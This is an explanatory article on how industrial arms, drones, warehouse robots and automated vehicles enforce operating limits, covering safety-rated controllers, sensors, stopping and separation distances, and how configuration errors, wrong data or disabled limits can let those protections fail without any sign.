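# How robots enforce operating boundaries and what happens when those limits silently fail

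## What an operating boundary is and how it can fail silently

An operating boundary is any limit on where, at what distance, how fast or under what conditions a robot may operate. Examples include a line that a welding arm must not cross, a height above which a drone must not climb, and a rule that keeps a driverless taxi off flooded roads. Robots need such limits because they move under their own power, often near people, and a broken part or a programming error can send them somewhere nobody planned.

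Factory robots are mostly jointed arms that work from a fixed base. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for US workplace safety inspectors, distinguishes three spaces around an arm. The maximum space is everything the arm and its tool could reach, the restricted space is the part that limiting devices keep the arm within, and the operating space is the part its program actually uses. Fences or sensors protect a safeguarded space around the arm. Some arms also slow down or stop as a worker comes near, and an arm's speed is limited to 250 millimetres per second while a worker programs it from close by. Limits on operating conditions come mainly from the manufacturer's specification. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 international standard for industrial robots, does not cover the hazards of extreme climates, freezers or strong magnetic fields that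 fall outside that specification.

Drones and service robots, such as delivery and cleaning machines, usually work without physical fences. A geofence limits where a drone may fly. Software checks the drone's estimated position against this virtual boundary on a map. Many service robots have keep-out zones, which are mapped areas that the route planner must avoid. Operators may also cap speed near people or prohibit operation in strong wind or on steep ramps.

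For automated vehicles, the most important limits are the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, including roads, areas and weather. Developers specify these conditions as an operational design domain. A robot arm that swings through a fence line is immediately a hazard. By contrast, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system outside its design domain may perform worse without necessarily becoming unsafe.

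### The five steps behind every limit

Enforcing a limit takes five steps. Someone defines the limit, sensors measure the robot's state, a controller compares the two, the machine responds, and a final check confirms that the response worked. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a simple case, a limit on how far each joint of an arm may turn. The installer sets an upper and a lower angle. If a joint is heading past either one, the controller slows it or starts a stop early enough to keep it within the limits.

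Where the boundary is drawn depends on when the arm starts to brake. If a robot arm brakes before it reaches the limit, its installer doesn't need to allow for stopping distance. If a limiting device acts only when the arm reaches it, the arm keeps moving briefly, so OSHA sets the edge of the restricted space at the farthest point the arm can reach after the device has acted.

A fault can enter at any step:

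1. Define: an installer fits a longer gripper and leaves the old limit in the settings, so the tool reaches past a line that the wrist respects.
2. Measure: a drone's satellite receiver puts it thirty metres from its true position, and the drone crosses its geofence while its estimated position stays inside.
3. Compare: the software checks only the tip of the tool, and the elbow of the arm swings through the boundary. Doosan Robotics' *Space Limit*, a page of an arm maker's manual, offers installers a choice between checking the tool point alone and checking the whole body.
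4. Respond: a worn brake lets the arm run on too far. When a stop cuts drive power immediately, the stopping distance depends partly on the temperature, wear and dirt of the brakes, according to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers.
5. Confirm: an arm stops with its motors still powered, nothing checks that it stays still, and it creeps. DGUV accepts a powered stop after a protective device has acted only if the control system safely monitors the standstill.

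Some limits are far harder to measure than others. An encoder, which is a rotation sensor, can measure a joint angle directly, but software has to recognise deep water on a road from camera images or other sensor data. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the robot is still within its limits. Dario and colleagues find that traditional monitors are effective where instruments can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and engineers can write the hazards down as rules. They describe monitoring as especially difficult for computer vision, which often has no simple second source of information to check against.

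### Safe and dangerous failures, detected and undetected

Engineers classify failures of protective equipment by their effect and by whether the equipment detects them. The usual reference is IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, meaning protection that depends on a control system working correctly. exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), a position paper from a safety consultancy, explains the terms plainly. After a dangerous failure, the protection does not respond when it is needed. A safe failure puts the equipment into its safe condition when there is no need. A failure is detected if automatic diagnostic tests find it.

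| | Self-checks detect it | Self-checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe failure | The cable of a hand-held programming unit breaks. Its emergency-stop circuit opens, the arm stops, and the controller reports the open circuit. | Dirt covers the reflector of a light beam at the entrance to a robot cell. The arm stops as though somebody had walked in, and no fault message appears. |
| Dangerous failure | One of two processors computes a wrong arm position. The processors compare results and disagree, and a shutdown device cuts the drive power. | The contacts of a door switch stick together. The controller reads an open cell door as shut, and the arm keeps running. |

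A silent failure is both dangerous and undetected. The limit has stopped protecting, and neither the robot nor its operator receives any sign of it. The fault can persist because a limit does nothing visible during normal work. An arm with a stuck door switch welds the same seams at the same pace as an arm with a working one. The difference appears when somebody opens the door, unless a proof test (a periodic test for faults that self-checks miss) finds the fault first.

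The table's categories are less firm than they look, because how a failure is classified depends on the standard and on the device's purpose. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that since 2010 IEC 61508 has counted a failure as safe only if it puts the system in a safe state or makes that more likely. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, stays closer to the older definition, so a fault that counts as safe in a car may not count as safe in a machine. The article also describes a toxic gas sensor in which one digital bit sticks at zero, so that it reads one percentage point too low. This makes an alarm less likely, which suggests a dangerous failure, but the error is within the sensor's stated accuracy, so an engineer could argue that it has no effect. In a sensor that measures the distance between a robot and a person, the same stuck bit would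 be a safe failure, because a low reading would stop the robot early.

"Detected" also has a wider and a narrower sense. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* reports that IEC 61508 counts periodic tests and inspections by operators as detection. exida uses the word only for faults found by automatic tests and calls faults that people find "revealed". The narrower sense is the right one for silent failure, because a periodic inspection does not protect a worker who enters the cell before the inspection finds the fault.

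Self-checks can also break. exida puts these faults in a separate class because the limit still works and only the ability to find later faults is lost. Analog Devices considers the argument for calling them dangerous but prefers to say that they have no effect on the protection. Either way, a broken self-check moves later faults from the left column of the table to the right, and the robot's behaviour does not change when the self-check breaks.

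People can still get hurt after a safe failure. The OSHA manual describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. Dirt on the reflector had apparently kept the robot still. A failure is called safe because of the state it leaves the machine in, but this robot could leave that state without anyone pressing a start button.

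### Four cases that are easily confused

When a robot hurts someone or ends up where it should not be, people tend to say its limits failed. That can mean four different things, and each needs a different repair.

A wrong limit fails to protect against hazards even if the robot obeys it and the sensors, processors and brakes all work properly. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that hazards can remain if the settings differ from those the risk assessment found necessary, even though the company builds each of these safety functions to a recognised safety level. Self-checks offer little help because no component has failed.

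In an unnoticed breach, the limit is right but the measurement or the comparison goes wrong, as with the stuck door switch. Afterward, this can be hard to distinguish from a wrong limit. OSHA describes a worker who entered the restricted space of a running robot and was caught between the back of the arm and a post. One possible cause OSHA lists is inadequate perimeter guarding that let a person walk in without triggering a stop. The limit was wrong if no sensor covered that route, and the layout needs to change. If a sensor covered the route but did not react, the breach went unnoticed and a part needs replacing.

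A boundary can also fail when a robot detects a breach but responds inadequately. In April 2026 an empty robotaxi of the US company Waymo slowed but still drove into a flooded section of a Texas road with a limit of 40 miles per hour. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents stating that a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be too deep to cross. The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall report at NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, Waymo first used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which its cars might meet a flooded higher-speed road. This changed the limit and made such encounters rarer, but a car that still met deep water would have responded as before until it received the final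 remedy, which Waymo was then developing.

A disabled limit is one that a person or a signal has switched off, often legitimately. DGUV lists two manual modes in which a cell's safeguards may be open or ineffective, because people have to go inside to program and test the arm. The slower mode instead protects them by limiting the arm to at most 250 millimetres per second and letting it move only while the worker holds an enabling switch. Muting, the planned deactivation of a sensor during part of the robot's cycle, is also routine. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion standard for complete robot cells, has separate clauses on muting and on overriding protective devices.

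A limit can fail silently when it is off but people assume it is on. Doosan Robotics arms can tie a space limit to an input signal and disable the limit when that signal is absent. If a broken wire has the same effect as deliberately switching the limit off, one loose connection removes the limit, whereas a broken wire in an emergency-stop circuit stops the machine. People also switch limits off to save time or trouble. DGUV notes that German robot accident statistics include cases of bypassed safeguards, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the standard for safety-related control systems, has a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions.

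An unnoticed breach is the clearest example of silent failure. The other three cases are only sometimes silent. A wrong limit triggers no alarm because nothing has broken. A worn brake can go unnoticed until the first hard stop, though by then the robot has detected the breach. A disabled limit is silent if no lamp or message shows that it is off.

### What makes a limit safety-rated

Two limits can look identical on a screen but differ greatly in how much they should be trusted. A safety-rated limit is one that engineers have built and assessed to a stated reliability for protecting people. ISO's 2023 standard defines five performance levels for the control systems behind such limits, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The levels are based on how often the protection fails dangerously per hour. Designers estimate this rate from the system's structure, the reliability of its components, the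 share of dangerous faults that self-checks detect, and the chance that one event disables several parts together.

The level depends on the risk. DGUV reproduces a decision graph that sets it from three factors: how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If the injury could be serious, exposure is frequent and escape is possible under some conditions, the graph leads to level d. The edition of the robot standard described in the guide normally required level d for industrial robots, with a structure in which no single fault disables the protection. This usually means two channels that check each other and can shut down the drives. ISO's 2025 edition added two robot classes for functional safety requirements, so the robot's class now matters too.

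An ordinary software setting carries no such assurance. According to DGUV, the program that moves an arm through its tasks normally does not meet the safety requirements, even if it has never sent the arm too far. *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells*, guidance from the robot manufacturer ABB, likewise calls the operating space "not a safe limitation". It also warns against relying on collision sensors and over-current protection, which are there to protect the machine. ABB does accept software limits that meet the required safety level.

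A safety-rated limit can still fail silently because the structure that robot standards specify detects only some faults automatically, though its designers have had to show that such failures should be rare. The rating also covers only how reliably the system enforces a value, not whether the value is right. OSHA recommends monitoring checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to check quickly whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection, but a matching checksum cannot show that the original settings were correct.

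These requirements are also limited to industrial robots. The 2025 ISO standard excludes airborne robots and service robots that the public can reach. DGUV suggests that designers may apply the industrial requirements to a non-industrial robot that has no standard of its own, but they don't have to. A drone's geofence or a cleaning robot's keep-out zone may therefore be an ordinary software setting, unless another rule requires more or the manufacturer chooses to do more.

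## How a factory robot arm is kept inside its workspace

A factory arm usually has several limits at once. A steel block can physically stop a joint, and a switch can signal that a joint has reached a certain angle. Software in the motion controller can reject movements past a set value, and a separate safety controller can cut power to the motors if the arm goes too far anyway. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the half of the 2025 industrial robot standard written for robot makers, has clauses on mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limiting, and on dynamic limiting, in which the restricted space changes while the robot works.

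### Steel stops, switches and ordinary software

A mechanical stop needs no sensor or program, so a false reading cannot defeat it, but it is crude because it limits only one joint at a time. *Safe collaboration with ABB robots* (Behnisch, 2008), a white paper from the robot maker, explains that complicated layouts usually ruled out mechanical limits, so fences traditionally stood beyond the arm's full reach. Stops are especially awkward on the second and third joints, which let the arm bend over backwards. The arm needs the range of these joints to work in front of its base, so a stop that kept it out of the area behind would also shorten its reach in front.

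Switches can divide the space more finely. On older arms, position switches on the first three joints showed whether the robot was entering a particular area. Limit switches typically guarded a robot's track, since a programmed movement past the end could cause damage. A switch only produces a signal, so something else has to stop the arm. The electronic replacement that Behnisch describes also only produced a signal, and it had to be connected to a safety relay or a safety PLC (an industrial controller built for protective functions). Zero volts meant that the robot was in the guarded zone, so a broken wire had the same effect as a robot in that zone.

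Ordinary software limits work earlier, while the controller is still planning a movement. ABB's *Application manual* (2025) for SafeMove, its safety-rated system for limiting arms, describes a planning aid called SafeMove Assistant, which reads the safety-rated limits and plans movements to stay within them. By default it holds the arm to 96 percent of any speed limit, and it stops the arm before a forbidden zone. ABB states that the aid is not a safety function. It does not account for path corrections made at a lower level of the controller, so an arm that follows a moving conveyor is more likely to reach the safety-rated limit.

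This arrangement spares a factory many abrupt stops. But if the ordinary limit always turns the arm back in time, the arm never reaches the safety-rated limit in normal production, and nobody learns whether that limit still works. ABB therefore tells installers to switch the aid off before they test the safety-rated limits.

### How two channels check the arm's position

SafeMove's safety controller checks that the motors are following their commands and that the arm is within its limits.

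For the first job, the robot's main computer calculates where each motor should be and sends this ordered position to the drive system and the safety controller at the same time. The drive system separately reports each motor's actual position, measured by a rotation sensor called a resolver. Each value gives the position within a single turn, so counters in the drive system and the safety controller keep track of full turns. ABB treats the ordered position as one channel and the measured position as the other.

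A motor always lags slightly behind its command, so the safety controller permits a small difference. If the difference grows too large, the controller brakes the arm, cuts motor power and records the event. The resolver can be checked separately because it outputs the sine and cosine of the shaft angle, whose squares always add up to 1. A sum clearly different from 1 points to a fault in the measurement.

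The second job requires geometry. Joint angles alone do not show where the tool is, so the safety controller has to combine them with the lengths of the arm's parts and the dimensions of the tool. Imagine a simplified arm that moves in one plane. Its upper arm is 1.0 metre long and its forearm 0.8 metres, and a 0.3-metre tool points straight out from the forearm. If the upper arm is raised 30 degrees above the horizontal and the forearm 45 degrees, the horizontal reach is:

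1.0 × cos 30° + (0.8 + 0.3) × cos 45° ≈ 1.64 metres

With a virtual wall at 1.70 metres, the tool is 6 centimetres inside. A real arm has more joints and moves in three dimensions, but the principle is the same. In SafeMove, two processors calculate the arm's position in parallel, and the system compares the results with limits an authorised user has entered. If the arm is outside a limit, the safety controller stops it or switches an output signal, depending on the settings.

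Installers can limit a robot arm's joint angles, the space it moves through, or both. A joint limit is a range of allowed angles, and the arm can violate it while the tool is still somewhere that looks safe. A space limit is a zone drawn around the robot or around something it must not hit. The installer encloses the tool and arm in simple virtual shapes, such as spheres and capsules, and the controller checks these against the zone's borders. The installer also decides whether the zone applies to the upper arm as well as the tool.

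The calculation depends on the turn counters. If a joint moves while the power is off, the safety controller's count of motor turns may no longer be correct. The arm then has to go to a known position, where the controller compares the calculated joint positions with stored ones. ABB says this check covers errors such as a wrong turn count, a wrong calibration value or the wrong arm. Until the check succeeds, the supervision functions are inactive and the arm can move only in manual mode at reduced speed. This loss of protection is easy to notice because production stops.

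ABB rates the system at performance level d, with the usual structure that tolerates any single fault. ABB quotes a clause from the 2011 edition of the robot standard that also requires the fault to be detected by the next time the protection is needed, but only "whenever reasonably practicable".

SafeMove protects some machines only partly and others not at all. It does not support delta robots, whose parallel arms meet at a single tool. For an arm carried by a gantry, it can supervise the joints but not zones or tools. It can supervise an arm that holds a motor-driven welding gun, but not the gun's own moving axis.

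### Three ways to stop, and the room they need

A stop can remove motor power at once, remove it after the arm has come to rest, or leave it on. Behnisch takes these three categories from EN 60204, a European standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Stop category | Motor power | Path of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller removes power immediately, and mechanical brakes stop the arm. | The arm does not follow its programmed path as it slows. |
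| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, and the controller removes power when it has stopped. | The arm stays on its programmed path. |
| 2 | The motors stop the arm under control and keep their power. | The arm stops without continuing to its next programmed position. |

A category 0 stop does not depend on the motors, but the arm may hit nearby equipment as it leaves its path. A category 1 stop avoids this as long as the drives work properly. SafeMove therefore monitors the braking in any category 1 stop that the safety controller starts. If the arm slows too gradually, the safety controller switches to category 0, and it always does so after one second. SafeMove does not monitor category 1 stops that begin elsewhere, for example in the ordinary robot controller.

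A powered stop needs monitoring, and ABB offers a standstill function that triggers a category 0 stop if a supervised joint starts to move. The reaction takes a moment, so the arm may jerk slightly. ABB warns that working beneath an unbalanced joint that gravity could pull down may require performance level e, which SafeMove does not reach. Such work may need additional mechanical stops.

No category stops an arm instantly. The distance it travels has two parts: the distance covered before braking begins and the distance covered during braking. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* a constant deceleration, then:

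stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

In an invented example, a tool is moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.4 metres while braking, for a total of 0.6 metres. At half the speed, the total is 0.2 metres. The same arithmetic applies to any arm.

This matters because SafeMove starts braking only after the arm has crossed the limit, whereas the Universal Robots joint limits described earlier trigger braking in advance. If a fence stands 2.4 metres from the robot's base, the virtual wall in this example can be no more than 1.8 metres from the base. Otherwise, the tool could hit the fence even if every component worked as designed. Some factories can move the wall outward by lowering the safety-rated speed limit. Protecting someone walking toward the arm requires a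 separate calculation that includes the person's movement.

A robot arm's stopping distance depends on its model, load, position and speed. Behnisch notes that ABB publishes worst-case tables for each model but recommends that the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell, measure the distance on site. ABB tells testers to drive the arm into each limit at the highest permitted speed and check that enough room remains. The distance can also change as brakes wear, and OSHA recommends checking stopping performance periodically.

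### When a working limit relies on false data

The two channels can agree on a tool position that is wrong. They compare motor positions, but both processors use the same stored tool dimensions, base position and zone coordinates. If one of those entries is wrong, both processors make the same error, and the self-checks don't detect it.

**Wrong tool dimensions.** If a technician replaces the 0.3-metre tool in the earlier example with a 0.45-metre one but does not update the safety settings, the safety controller still calculates a reach of 1.64 metres, which is 6 centimetres inside the virtual wall. The real reach is 1.75 metres, which is 5 centimetres beyond it.

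The mistake is easy to make because the robot program and the safety controller each have their own tool record. ABB stresses that the two must match. A technician who updates only the program may still get accurate welds, and so have no reason to suspect the safety record. In cells that swap tools automatically, the wrong record can also be selected. The most capable version of SafeMove stores up to 16 tools, and ABB requires a safety-rated connection to supervise which one is selected. To test a tool record, ABB has the installer try to move the tool across a zone border, then turn the tool and repeat the test with other parts of it. The robot must stop before the tool itself reaches the border.

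**Wrong payload.** ISO defines payload as the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the gripper and the workpiece. In SafeMove, the payload setting affects how much lag the safety controller accepts between the ordered and measured positions, so a wrong value can distort that comparison. An unexpectedly heavy load also lengthens the stop. If the load reduced the deceleration in the earlier example from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would grow from 0.6 to 0.7 metres, and a virtual wall with no spare margin would be 10 centimetres too far out.

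Some arms that work close to people also limit contact force. They estimate it from joint torques or motor currents, and by default the estimate accounts for the mass of the tool but not of anything the tool holds. For one arm model, ABB offers a function that checks the selected payload during a short test movement, but it detects changes only in designated zones. If the gripper drops a part elsewhere, the controller keeps calculating as if the arm were still carrying it.

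The base frame is the coordinate system that locates the arm relative to the floor. If an installer turns the base by one degree and leaves the zones unchanged, a tool 2.5 metres away shifts sideways by about 44 millimetres. The check that compares joint positions with stored values can still pass, because turning the whole robot does not change the angles between its parts. In the manual for FlexMT, a ready-made cell for loading machine tools, ABB (2014) makes the integrator responsible for changing and retesting the SafeMove settings when the robot is mounted in an alternative position.

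A safety-rated system has no boundary until someone configures one. The factory setting in ABB's configuration app has no safe zones, no tool data and no shapes around the arm. An installer has to add them, load them into the safety controller and restart it. Even a correctly drawn zone may not stop the robot, because the installer can set a violation to change only an output signal. If no safety PLC acts on that signal, the arm keeps moving.

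The activation wiring can reduce this risk. A SafeMove limit that depends on an input signal becomes active when the signal is zero, so a broken wire tends to switch the limit on. The Doosan Robotics limit described earlier is instead off when the signal is absent.

Installers also need to work on a cell before all its protection is ready. SafeMove's service mode turns off all safety supervision and sets the violation outputs to the value that means "no violation". A safety PLC that reads only those outputs therefore receives the same signal whether the robot is within its limits or the limits are off. To reduce the danger, ABB displays the mode on the hand-held unit and restores supervision automatically when somebody selects automatic or full-speed manual operation.

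Another setting excludes a robot from the safety configuration, for example because SafeMove does not support that model. The robot then behaves as though no safety module were installed. It needs neither synchronisation nor a locked configuration, and nothing supervises its reduced speed in manual mode. If someone chooses this setting for a supported robot and forgets about it, the robot runs without SafeMove's protection and without the usual reminders.

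ABB guards against these errors with a formal approval process. A safety technician tests the configuration and marks it as validated, and the person responsible for safety then approves and locks it. If a certain installation option is selected, locking also stops one type of system reset from replacing the configuration. A changed checksum also produces a log entry. The value of the approval still depends on the quality of the test. For a space limit, ABB asks for trials at two or more points on every side of the zone, including its top and bottom. These trials compare the stored model with the real cell, which the two channels cannot do.

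### What the 2025 robot standard requires

ISO 10218 divides responsibility between the robot maker and the integrator. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm without a tool, a task or surroundings has no finished workspace to assess. It covers the arm's design, its stopping functions, ways of limiting its motion, and the detection of faults in its safety functions, with mandatory annexes on the safety functions and on measuring stopping time and distance. Makers must also supply information on stopping, functional safety and changes to component parts.

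ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished cell, including the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. The integrator must establish the restricted space, limit the arm's motion to it and give the user information about the limiting devices. To address the configuration errors described above, both parts cover the settings for the payload and the tool centre point (the reference point on the tool), and Part 2 also covers verification and validation of the safety-function settings. The integrator is therefore responsible for showing that the settings suit the cell, even if the maker has supplied a sound limiting function.

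The main change from the 2011 edition is in functional safety. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the revision spells out requirements the old text left implied. ISO also added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, and a test for the maximum force of arms in the first of its two new robot classes. It moved most of its earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a space into Part 2. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that is acceptable with a soft gripper might be dangerous with a blade.

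The standard applies to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. Both parts exclude airborne, underwater, military, police, space, medical and household robots, service robots within the public's reach, and machines that lift or carry people. An arm mounted on a mobile platform can still count as an industrial robot, but the standard does not cover hazards from the platform's movement.

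The new edition cancels and replaces the 2011 one, but its Part 1 does not apply to robots made before it was published in February 2025, so arms built to the old and new editions can work in the same plant. ABB's 2025 SafeMove manual still lists the 2011 edition of Part 1 among the standards SafeMove was designed to meet.

Countries and regions adopt ISO's standard separately. Europe's version of Part 1 is EN ISO 10218-1:2025. The United States and Canada publish theirs as R15.06 and Z434, and in February 2025 Control Design reported that both countries were preparing new editions, which it expected later that year. The OSHA manual for US inspectors still refers to the 2012 edition of R15.06. The manual advises employers to require compliance with the standard in the integrator's contract and to verify it, usually when they accept the finished cell on site.

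## How sensors detect a person in a robot's path or cell

Limits on an arm's position protect people who stay outside its space. But workers have to enter robot cells to load parts, clear jams and make repairs, and mobile robots in warehouses share their aisles with staff. Robots therefore also need sensors that detect a person and make the robot slow down or stop.

### What each device senses

| Device | What it senses | What it misses |
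|---|---|---|
| Interlocked gate | Whether a door in the fence is open | Anyone already inside, and anyone who climbs the fence |
| Light curtain | An interruption in a row of parallel light beams | A person who has passed right through, or a hand that reaches over or under the beams |
| Laser scanner | Light reflected from objects in a flat, fan-shaped area | Body parts above or below that plane, and anything behind another object |
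| Pressure-sensitive mat | Weight on the floor | A person who steps over it or stands on a machine frame |
| Safety-rated camera | An object that covers a known pattern, or distances measured from two viewpoints | Anything outside the picture or behind another object |

A light curtain signals that a space is clear only while its receiver detects light from the sender, so a dead sender or a dirty lens stops the robot. A laser scanner instead detects objects by the light they reflect back to it. A very dark or mirror-like object may return too little light, and the scanner then gives the same reading as it would for an empty area.

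A light curtain also has gaps between its beams, so a hand can push some way through before a thick enough part interrupts a beam. The curtain's detection capability, *d*, is the width of the thinnest object it reliably detects. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, calculates how far the hand can get through as 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects therefore has to stand 128 millimetres farther from the robot than one that detects 14-millimetre objects.

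Someone could also open a gate and reach the arm before it stops. ISO's standard on the positioning of safeguards, revised in 2024, therefore covers gates as well as sensors. Some gates stay locked until the arm stops moving.

### Detecting entry and detecting presence

A gate switch and an upright light curtain detect entry. Once the gate has closed or the beams are clear, their signals are the same whether the person has left or is still inside. A mat or a scanner that covers the cell floor detects presence, and its signal lasts as long as the person stays in that area.

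The difference matters wherever a person can get completely inside the safeguarded space. Suppose a technician opens a gate, which stops the arm, and walks behind a conveyor to free a jammed part. The gate swings shut. A colleague outside sees a closed gate and an idle robot, presses reset and starts the program, and the arm moves while the technician is within its reach.

All the equipment in this cell is working. The switch correctly signaled that the gate was open and then that it was closed, but the designer assumed that a closed gate meant an empty cell.

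A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after the gate closes until someone deliberately resets it, but that person may not be able to see the whole cell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of the industrial robot standard and found that only the 2025 edition explicitly defines the restart interlock.

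ISO therefore requires further measures to prevent a reset while someone is inside. If the cell has no sensor to detect people inside it, the reset button must be out of their reach. This stops a worker from resetting the cell while standing in it, but a colleague outside could still do so. A presence sensor can block the reset for as long as it detects someone. During repairs, the technician can also lock the power off.

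Presence sensing can make a reset button unnecessary. OSHA describes a monitored stop in which the motors keep their power and the robot may resume by itself, as long as continued sensing shows no worker in the space. Automatic restart makes the sensor's blind spots more dangerous. If a worker climbs onto a machine frame above the scanner's plane, the scanner no longer detects them, and the robot can restart without anyone pressing a button.

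### How much distance a stop needs

Detection helps only if it comes early enough. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between person and robot that still lets the robot stop before contact. If the person and the robot each approach at a constant speed until braking begins, and the person then keeps walking, the distance is:

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*

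- *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed towards the robot.
- *T*<sub>r</sub> is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking.
- *T*<sub>s</sub> is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill.
- *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed towards the person before it brakes.
- *S*<sub>s</sub> is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, which is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection.
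- *Z* is the combined uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives the same terms, taken from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for shared workspaces. ISO has since absorbed most of that specification into its 2025 standard. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the distance formulas are now in an annex that is binding on anyone who applies the standard.

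For fixed devices such as light curtains, the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics gives the 2024 formula as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*. Here *K* is the approach speed, *T* is the total response time and *D*<sub>DS</sub> is the new name for the intrusion distance. The formula has no separate term for the robot's travel because *S* is the distance to the edge of the hazard zone, which already includes everywhere the moving parts can go.

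In an invented cell, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds, and the braking distance is 0.15 metres. *C* and *Z* together come to 0.30 metres. Later, worn brakes or a heavier load double both the stopping time and the braking distance.

| Part of the distance | As installed | With the longer stop |
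|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot is still | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainty | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation needed | 1.19 m | 1.82 m |

The scanner's field still extends 1.19 metres, so it is now 0.63 metres too short. Most of the shortfall, 0.48 metres, is the distance the person walks in the extra 0.3 seconds the robot takes to stop. No alarm sounds because the scanner only checks whether anyone has crossed a stored outline, not how long the robot takes to stop.

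If someone walks in and the errors use up the whole 0.30-metre allowance, the robot reaches them just over a third of a second after detection, while still moving at more than half a metre per second. OSHA advises employers to recheck the safety distances as well as the stopping performance.

The result also depends on the assumed walking speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 1.6 metres per second when no sensor measures the person's speed, and 2.0 for distances below half a metre. ISO's distances do not account for running, jumping or falling, and they apply only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running into the original cell at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the robot stopped, instead of 0.64.

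Some designers assume that people move at less than walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second, citing the size of the workspace, and calls the resulting distance conservative. With the paper's reaction and stopping times, assuming 1.6 metres per second would have added about 18 centimetres to that distance.

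The calculation is more complicated for a walking robot because its stopping time varies with its balance control and the phase of its step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest stopping time measured. If the robot walks towards the light curtain, its speed also adds to the person's.

### Why factories want smaller fields

A large field lets the robot move faster, but it may reach into a walkway and stop the robot whenever somebody passes. With a small field, the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) looked for a better compromise in two working cells at two companies.

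A camera recorded where people walked and worked over several shifts. Software replayed those movements against several possible fields, counted the stops each field would have caused, and calculated the highest robot speed the separation formula allowed for each. In one cell, the recommended safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells.

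The test measured output, not injuries or near misses, and confidentiality agreements prevented publication of the full data. The camera did not control the robot, and a safety engineer had to review each proposal before anyone changed the field. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor proposal but could not shrink the field by itself.

Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies, and even those were reluctant to change a safety setup that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment. The same reluctance could leave a field at its original size after the brakes have worn.

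### Protective fields that move with the robot

A scanner on a warehouse robot moves with it, and the detection field ahead must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. With only one long field, the robot could not approach a shelf or turn in a narrow aisle without stopping, so designers store several. The robot's safety controller selects one according to speed, direction of travel and sometimes load.

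Suppose an unloaded robot has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. To stop for a person standing still, it needs a detection field about 0.43 metres long at 0.5 metres per second and 1.63 metres long at 1.5 metres per second. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 0.75 metres per second squared, the field must be 2.0 metres long at the higher speed.

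The controller can select the wrong field if a wheel sensor reads too low, a load switch sticks or a technician assigns the fields to the wrong speeds. If the 0.43-metre field stays active at 1.5 metres per second, the empty robot hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second because it has barely begun to brake. If a loaded robot uses the 1.63-metre field meant for an empty one, it still hits the person at about 0.5 metres per second.

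Neither mistake shows when the robot drives down an empty aisle. A field that is too short may seem like an improvement, because the robot stops less often for nearby people and shelves. The scanner works properly and signals that the selected field is clear.

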